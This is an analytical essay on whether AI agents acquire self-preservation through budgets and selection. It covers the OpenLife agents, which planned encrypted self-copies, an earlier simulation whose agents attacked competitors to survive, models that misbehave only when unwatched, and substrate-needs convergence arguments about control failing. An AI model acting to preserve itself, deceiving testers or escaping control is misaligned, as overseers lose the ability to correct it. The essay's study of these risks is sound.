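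Each agent had a budget, and every call to its language model cost money. An agent that ran out of money would stop running, which the team called operational death. The agents could write, publish, send messages and take payments. A timer activated them at intervals, and each time they read notes they had written earlier about who they were and how to act.

Heylighen observes that a language model does nothing between prompts, which is a common reason for thinking that AI can't act on its own. The timer counters this reason. *Against Coercion* (2026) replies that the inactivity is a design choice, because companies built chatbots to respond to requests. It also argues that any system with long-term goals has to keep track of whether it is still running, which amounts to a functional version of self-preservation.

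Masumori and colleagues started from software with an instruction that agents had no independent goals and must not pursue self-preservation, replication, resources or power. In late April the team removed this instruction and told the agents that they were artificial life. Spontaneous messages, which an agent sent when nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, then rose steeply. The team changed other things too, so it can't say how much of the rise came from the new instructions.

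The agents started each run with $600, and none earned enough to keep going before the money ran out. From 9 May the team paid a basic income of $15 a day. Around day 85, an agent called sami made the first sale when a stranger paid $5 for a book of its essays. That averages about six cents a day over the whole period. Another agent, liv, accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the email.

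The agents did develop some ways to protect themselves. They recorded how much they trusted each contact and warned one another about a fraudulent job site. They also drew up a procedure for moving an encrypted copy of an agent elsewhere if the other agents agreed that its host computer had failed.

Masumori and colleagues saw no harmful escalation, seizure of resources or attempts to escape containment. This is mildly reassuring, but six agents over twelve weeks give at most 72 agent-weeks of observation. If agents made such an attempt once every 24 agent-weeks on average, the chance of seeing none would still be

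e^(−72/24) ≈ 5%

or higher if some agents ran for less time. People also monitored the agents and could halt any of them. Scarcity had worse effects in an earlier simulation by Masumori and Takashi Ikegami, in which language-model agents sometimes put their own survival ahead of assigned tasks and even attacked competitors.

The agents' budget was a poor substitute for a metabolism. They made no parts of themselves, and they "died" only because researchers had written a rule that stopped them. Nicholson would still call their purpose extrinsic. But OpenLife suggests that an agent can start acting to keep itself running without making its own parts, if people give it memory, a limited budget and suitable instructions.

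The experiment is also the defenders' best evidence about present systems. Masumori and colleagues found that a model that solves assigned problems competently is much weaker at finding and solving the problems that matter for its own survival. The agents largely lacked this second ability, which organisms inherit.

### Breeding AI or letting it run wild

If natural selection produces selfishness, it matters whether AI already undergoes it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks AI evolves the way farm animals do. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he distinguishes domestication, in which people decide what reproduces, from blind selection, in which whatever copies itself best takes over. He says AI has become the opposite of selfish because companies, regulators and customers all favour obedient and helpful models.

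Boudry was answering the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who warned in 2026 that AI development was getting closer to blind selection. One of their examples was the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites coding agents and keeps the promising ones. Boudry replies that the agents reproduce only if they do well on coding tests that people chose, so the program selects them as a breeder would.

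Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that the comparison with livestock fails because people select AI for intelligence, the trait that lets humans control other animals, whereas nobody breeds cows for it. Boudry answers that decades of selection have made chess programs far stronger than grandmasters but no harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only choose moves on a board. An agent that can use email, run code and spend money has many more ways to get out of control.

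A further objection is that breeders can select only for what they can see. Suppose that 90 trial versions of a model misbehave openly and 10 misbehave only when nobody is watching. Each round of tests removes 90% of the open cases but only 10% of the hidden ones:

| Round of tests | Misbehave openly | Misbehave only when unwatched |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 10 |
| After one | 9 | 9 |
| After two | 0.9 | 8.1 |

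In this invented example, domestication works, cutting the number of bad versions from 100 to 9, but most of those that remain are the kind that testers find hardest to catch. Nobody knows the real figures. Boudry thinks it is premature to say that today's models deceive anyone, because a model in a story about a rogue AI will just continue the story. That could explain the blackmail, but a model that can send emails may send a real one as it continues the story.

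Boudry grants that AI would become dangerous if it went feral, meaning it reproduced without human supervision. He thinks this will probably happen at some point, by accident or through malice. Attempts to wipe out feral AI would then favour the versions hardest to remove, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He supports a ban on self-replicating agents. Heylighen ends with a similar warning that AI agents could become intelligent parasites and compete with people for electricity if they copied themselves with variation.

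Boudry still doesn't expect a catastrophe. Hackers and antivirus companies have been fighting for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. One exception is a chytrid fungus that has probably wiped out dozens of species of frogs and other amphibians since the 1980s. It infects many species, so it can survive the loss of any one of them. Boudry himself mentions another exception, the large animals that early humans hunted to extinction, and attributes it to the hunters' unusual intelligence and technology. Feral AI might have those advantages too, though he points out that it would also face domesticated AI working for people.

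### Machines that gather their own energy

In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, the engineer Ali Hossaini (2025) accepts most of the biological view, including that intelligence doesn't motivate anything and that present AI only pursues goals set from outside. For him, real agents capture energy, maintain themselves and reproduce. Bacteria did all this long before anything on Earth could think, so he fears that machines could become agents long before they become superintelligent.

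One of his examples of a simple machine behaving in complex ways is a crude robot from 1998 that used a small neural network to learn to avoid obstacles and identify objects. He argues that such a robot could spread like an invasive species if it could also make its own replacements. No existing robot comes close to doing so.

Hossaini lists smallpox and zebra mussels as examples of the harm such machines might do. But he says that viruses, unlike bacteria, can't process energy, so smallpox isn't an agent by his definition. A system could therefore be as destructive as he fears without being an agent in his sense, if something else supplied the energy and did the copying.

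Hossaini wants engineering standards that would restrict machines from gathering energy directly from their surroundings. He also proposes energy audits of digital networks, to look for unexplained consumption that might reveal a self-sustaining system. These measures could catch a robot that gathered its own energy, as a bacterium does. They would be less likely to catch a program that spread like a virus, because the computers running it would draw power from the ordinary grid. The OpenLife agents, for example, needed money but never looked for electricity, which the companies running their models supplied.

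## Would machines' physical needs put them in conflict with living things?

Hossaini fears machines that gather energy for themselves. A small group of AI safety writers thinks self-maintaining machines would be dangerous even if their designers gave them only kind goals, because hardware and living bodies need different physical conditions. The philosopher Forrest Landry developed this argument under the name "substrate-needs convergence", and Remmelt Ellen and Will Petillo have explained it to wider audiences.

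The argument is about AI that can make and maintain all its own hardware, which is roughly what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. No such system exists. The series of posts *Substrate Needs Convergence* concludes that people can be safe only by never building one.

### How useful machines could ruin their surroundings

Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024) has nine steps, which come down to six:

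1. Machinery that repairs, copies and improves itself keeps changing. It learns new code, and its parts end up in new combinations.
2. No system can foresee every effect of these changes, because its sensors and its models of the world always leave something out.
3. Some changes happen to make a part of the system last longer or spread faster, and such parts become more common.
4. Preventing this takes more control than any system can have.
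5. Machines and organisms need incompatible conditions.
6. The growing machinery therefore changes the environment until nothing biological can live there, whatever goals the machines started with.

Suppose automated chip plants copy their settings from whichever plant makes the most chips. A sensor fails at one plant, so the plant stops cleaning its exhaust gas, which lets it make slightly more chips. The other plants copy its settings, and the air becomes more toxic even though no person or machine had that as a goal.

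In instrumental convergence, by contrast, an agent gathers resources because they help with its goal. In the chip plant example, nothing has to work out that dirty air is useful. Petillo compares the process to cancer, in which the immune system suppresses most cancerous cells but a few resist and can kill the body. Petillo's follow-up, *Lenses of Control*, presents the argument as an extension of instrumental convergence, in which the pull towards growth eventually overrides the goals that designers chose. If so, alignment (building AI whose goals fit what people want) would only delay the outcome.

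### How much control is enough?

Petillo and several critics agree that the argument turns on the fourth step. A simple model makes the disagreement more precise. Let x be the share of plants with a harmful change, and assume it is small. In each round of copying, these plants multiply faster than the others by a fraction s, inspectors remove a fraction d of them, and new errors add a share u:

next x = x(1 + s)(1 − d) + u

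If a harmful change gave plants a 2% growth advantage and there were no inspections, a change that began in one plant in a million would be as common as the normal settings after about 700 rounds. Inspectors could stop the spread by removing 2% of the harmful plants in each round. If they removed 10%, and one plant in 100,000 went wrong each round, the harmful share would settle at about 0.012%.

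Variation and selection therefore don't guarantee a loss of control. The outcome depends on how s compares with d, and nobody can measure either for machinery that doesn't exist yet.

Ellen, in the discussion of *The Control Problem* (2023), points out that inspection leaves behind whatever it fails to detect. Selection would then favour changes that are hard to detect, just as tests of AI models may leave the ones that misbehave only when unobserved. This problem is serious for hidden flaws in software but less so for toxic air, because anything that could kill all life would have large physical effects, and inspectors can measure the air without understanding the software. They could still notice too late if the damage took decades to appear.

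The fourth step also makes a much stronger claim, that no possible system could have enough control. In *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, Ellen, Landry and their collaborators planned a project to prove part of this claim. They wrote that nobody had yet constructed such a theorem in mathematical notation. Petillo claims only that the argument is plausible.

Roman Yen's *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* (2023), a summary of Landry's work, appeals to Rice's theorem from computer science. The theorem implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will behave safely. But engineers can often check particular programs, and they could refuse to run any that they can't check. Yen replies that nobody could make the AI follow such a rule. This conclusion follows mostly from Yen's definition of the AI as a machine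 with no limits on its decisions. The AI safety researcher Linda Linsefors, who thinks Landry has found a real risk, objected that nobody has to build AI that way.

### Can error correction stop the drift?

Evolution stops when copying is exact, as in some of Hintze's experiments, and computers can copy files almost perfectly. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping, keeping three copies and going with the majority reduces the chance of a wrong result to about

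3 × (1/1,000,000)² = 3 in a trillion

More copies would reduce it further.

Ellen replies that storing bits correctly doesn't guarantee correct behaviour. Someone can plant examples in a model's training data that make it misbehave when it later encounters a particular trigger, even though the computer stores every bit accurately. A system that learns from the world constantly takes in new variation, and error-correcting codes can't filter out bad lessons.

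Ellen is right about codes, but engineers have other methods. They can stop a model from learning after training, test each new version before copying it, and keep the old one in case the new one fails. These precautions make a system slower to adapt. It is unknown whether self-sufficient machinery could survive if it adapted more slowly, though a system without competitors would be under less pressure to adapt quickly.

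Another objection is that one coordinated AI would have no rivals and so would not undergo selection. Petillo answers that selection can act on the parts of a system, as it does on the cells of a body with cancer. That is correct, but bodies also show that large systems can control their parts. Elephants have far more cells than people, yet they don't die of cancer more often. One likely reason is that they have about 20 copies of a gene that stops damaged cells from multiplying, while people have one.

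Petillo's argument relies on a limit of the elephant comparison. Cancer kills the elephant, so natural selection favours elephants that suppress it. But a change that made machinery grow faster and harmed only people would benefit the machinery, so selection would not favour suppressing it. The AI's goals would have to lead it to suppress such changes and to keep doing so.

### Would a capable AI notice the damage?

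A commenter on *The Control Problem* thought that an AI that cared about people and was intelligent enough to see where its growth was leading would choose to do something else. In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, another reader said the argument seemed to require "an incompetent superintelligence". A third pointed out that engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that backups can cancel small errors before they add up.

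One reply cites a Boeing airliner that lost a panel in flight, even though two earlier crashes had led to closer checks. The incident shows that control sometimes fails, but the argument depends on failures accumulating until nobody can correct them. Instead, flying now has far fewer fatal accidents per flight than it did 50 years ago.

Petillo has a better reply in *Lenses of Control*. A system can do its job perfectly and still have effects that its designers never considered. Aircraft engineers are good at preventing crashes but have put much less effort into controlling what jet travel does to the rest of the world. The inventors of the plough wanted more food, and could not have foreseen that it would help bring about dense populations, ruling elites and large wars.

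People do sometimes correct such effects. Chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans damaged the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out, and the layer is now recovering. Petillo would reply that people had to act because they depend on the biosphere, and that AI would not depend on it. But that is a reason why an AI might not care about people, whereas the original argument was supposed to show that even an AI that did care would be unable to protect them.

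Yen makes the same change when considering whether an AI could simply keep temperature and a few other conditions within the range people need. Yen's main answer is that people would have nothing to offer the AI in return. Linsefors objects that this restates the ordinary alignment problem, which is that an AI won't look after people unless somebody builds it to.

### Do machines need a different planet?

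Carbon compounds mostly react with one another below about 500 °C, while silicon minerals mostly react above that temperature. Chip makers melt silicon at about 1,400 °C and etch it with acids that can kill people. Yen says that machines do better without oxygen and water, which cause rust, while most familiar organisms need both.

These differences are between conditions inside a furnace and conditions inside a body. The heat and acid in chip plants stay in sealed equipment, so people can and do live nearby. Chips also run best when cool, and chip plants use large amounts of clean water, so a hot, polluted planet would be bad for machines too. The fifth step is therefore too strong. Whether machines' needs conflict with those of living things depends on how much heat and waste factories release and how much land they use.

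Heat alone could be enough if growth never stopped. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space, at an average temperature of about 255 degrees above absolute zero. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so warming the planet by 10 °C would take roughly

120,000 × [(265/255)⁴ − 1] ≈ 20,000 terawatts

of extra heat. That is about 1,000 times the power people use now, and growth of 3% a year would reach it in about 230 years. More water vapour in the air would add to the warming. Solar power would add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

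This is within Landry's own estimate, which Ellen reports as less than 500 years. But the danger comes from unchecked growth rather than from silicon, so the calculation would apply equally to people if their use of nuclear power grew at the same rate.

Some critics suggest that machines could grow in space, where sunlight is plentiful and nothing rusts. Ellen answers that a population of machines would not all decide together to leave, and any that stayed could use Earth's resources to multiply. This is a good reason not to rely on machines leaving voluntarily, but Ellen assumes that nothing could make the remaining machines leave or stop them from multiplying.

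### Does protection have to be perfect?

Yen argues that organisms could survive only behind a barrier that machines maintained, and that the barrier would have to stay perfect forever, because a single gap would let in machines that multiply without limit.

A small risk that continues for ever does not always lead to disaster. If the chance of a fatal gap stayed at 10% per century, life would almost certainly be gone after 5,000 years. But if it started at 10% and halved every century as the barrier improved, the chance of surviving for ever would be

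0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 81%

A 19% chance of extinction would still be terrible, but it doesn't support the argument's conclusion that extinction is certain. People or friendly machines might also find and remove an invader that got through a gap.

Yen says machines would have no reason to maintain the barrier because people could not offer them useful physical work, thought or reproduction. Economists would object that trade can benefit both sides even when one side is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well. But trade may not help people much in practice. Horses could still pull carts after tractors arrived, but their work was often worth less than their feed, and their numbers in the United States fell by millions.

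In the discussion of *Designing for Perpetual Control*, a commenter proposed a reason for AIs to protect people that doesn't depend on trade. Because others might become stronger than any given AI, the AIs might agree to protect all individuals, including people. The commenter accepted that this would work only if AIs that lasted as individuals and had long-term interests held much of the power. Merging people with machines might also blur the line between the two groups. Ellen replied that machines would put their own needs first, and that the human parts of any hybrid would perform worse and eventually disappear.

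### Rivals and invaders in nature

In response to Linsefors's criticism, Landry proposed a general theory that two agents' interests converge over time to the extent that they share a metabolism, and otherwise diverge.

Ecology gives little support to this theory. In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two similar species of the single-celled *Paramecium* together on the same food, and one always died out. When he paired one of them with a third species that fed mostly at the bottom of the tube, both survived. Organisms with similar needs often compete most intensely. Partners often have very different chemistry, as when plants use the carbon dioxide that animals breathe out or leafhoppers depend on their bacteria.

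Asked whether carbon-based chips would solve the problem, Yen answers that people outcompeted chimpanzees for resources even though the two are built alike. This example also suggests that competition for resources matters more than the difference in substrate.

A standard equation for competition shows when different needs protect a population:

dN/dt = rN[1 − (N + αM)/K]

If a habitat can support K members of a population, and each of M rivals takes α times what one member needs, the population settles at K − αM. In a habitat that supports 1,000 animals, with α at 0.1, 2,000 rivals reduce the population to 800 and 10,000 eliminate it. α is smaller when the rivals' needs differ from the population's, but this protects the population only if the number of rivals stays limited.

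Most biological invasions do less harm than the argument implies. As a rule of thumb, about one in ten introduced species establishes itself in the wild, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. Introduced predators and diseases have caused many more known extinctions than introduced competitors have. The brown tree snake, for instance, reached Guam around the 1940s and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds by eating them.

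Self-sufficient machines could be worse than an ordinary invasive species, because nothing would eat them and organisms could not break down their remains. The best precedent may be the microbes that began to release oxygen as a waste product. Oxygen built up in the air about 2.4 billion years ago and poisoned many of the microbes then alive. So one form of life can change the whole planet's chemistry without having any goal. But the change did not remove every habitat for microbes that can't tolerate oxygen, which still live in mud and in animals' guts.

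### What would test the argument?

The third step is close to a logical truth, since it is just natural selection. Most of the other steps make claims about the world that researchers could investigate:

| Claim | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Learning machinery keeps producing changes that its copies inherit | Let AI agents modify and copy themselves in a sealed environment, and measure how far their behaviour drifts |
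| Changes that help growth escape control | Vary how strictly monitors check those agents, and see whether harmful changes level off or take over |
| Control gets harder as systems grow | Compare failure rates in small and large systems of the same kind, such as computer networks |
| Machines need conditions that kill organisms | Measure the heat, water use and waste of chip plants, and what it costs to clean them up |

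Tests like these could make the argument more or less plausible, but they could not prove that control is impossible for every system. A self-sufficient system that stayed within safe limits for centuries would be evidence against the argument, but nobody could safely run that experiment.

### Power, water and land today

Data centres already compete with people for electricity and water. They used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and some draw cooling water where water is scarce. This is evidence that machines' needs overlap with people's, so α is above zero.

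Companies build data centres because they expect to make money, and they would build fewer if electricity cost more or governments refused permission, so the growth of data centres is not evidence that machines are growing beyond anyone's control. Cars also compete with people and livestock for a crop, since about a third of the maize grown in the United States goes into making fuel. This is largely because laws require fuel companies to use ethanol, and Congress could change those laws.

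Competition between companies resembles selection in one way. Petillo observes that to maximize profits, firms often have to let the public pay for environmental damage. A company that spends more on clean production may then lose business to one that doesn't, even if both companies' managers would prefer cleaner air. Governments can change this by taxing or banning the damage, which raises d in the chip-plant model.

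Present competition for resources therefore results from human choices, including choices that markets make hard to avoid. Evidence for substrate-needs convergence would be machinery that kept expanding after its owners and governments had tried to stop it, because the versions that evaded them multiplied.
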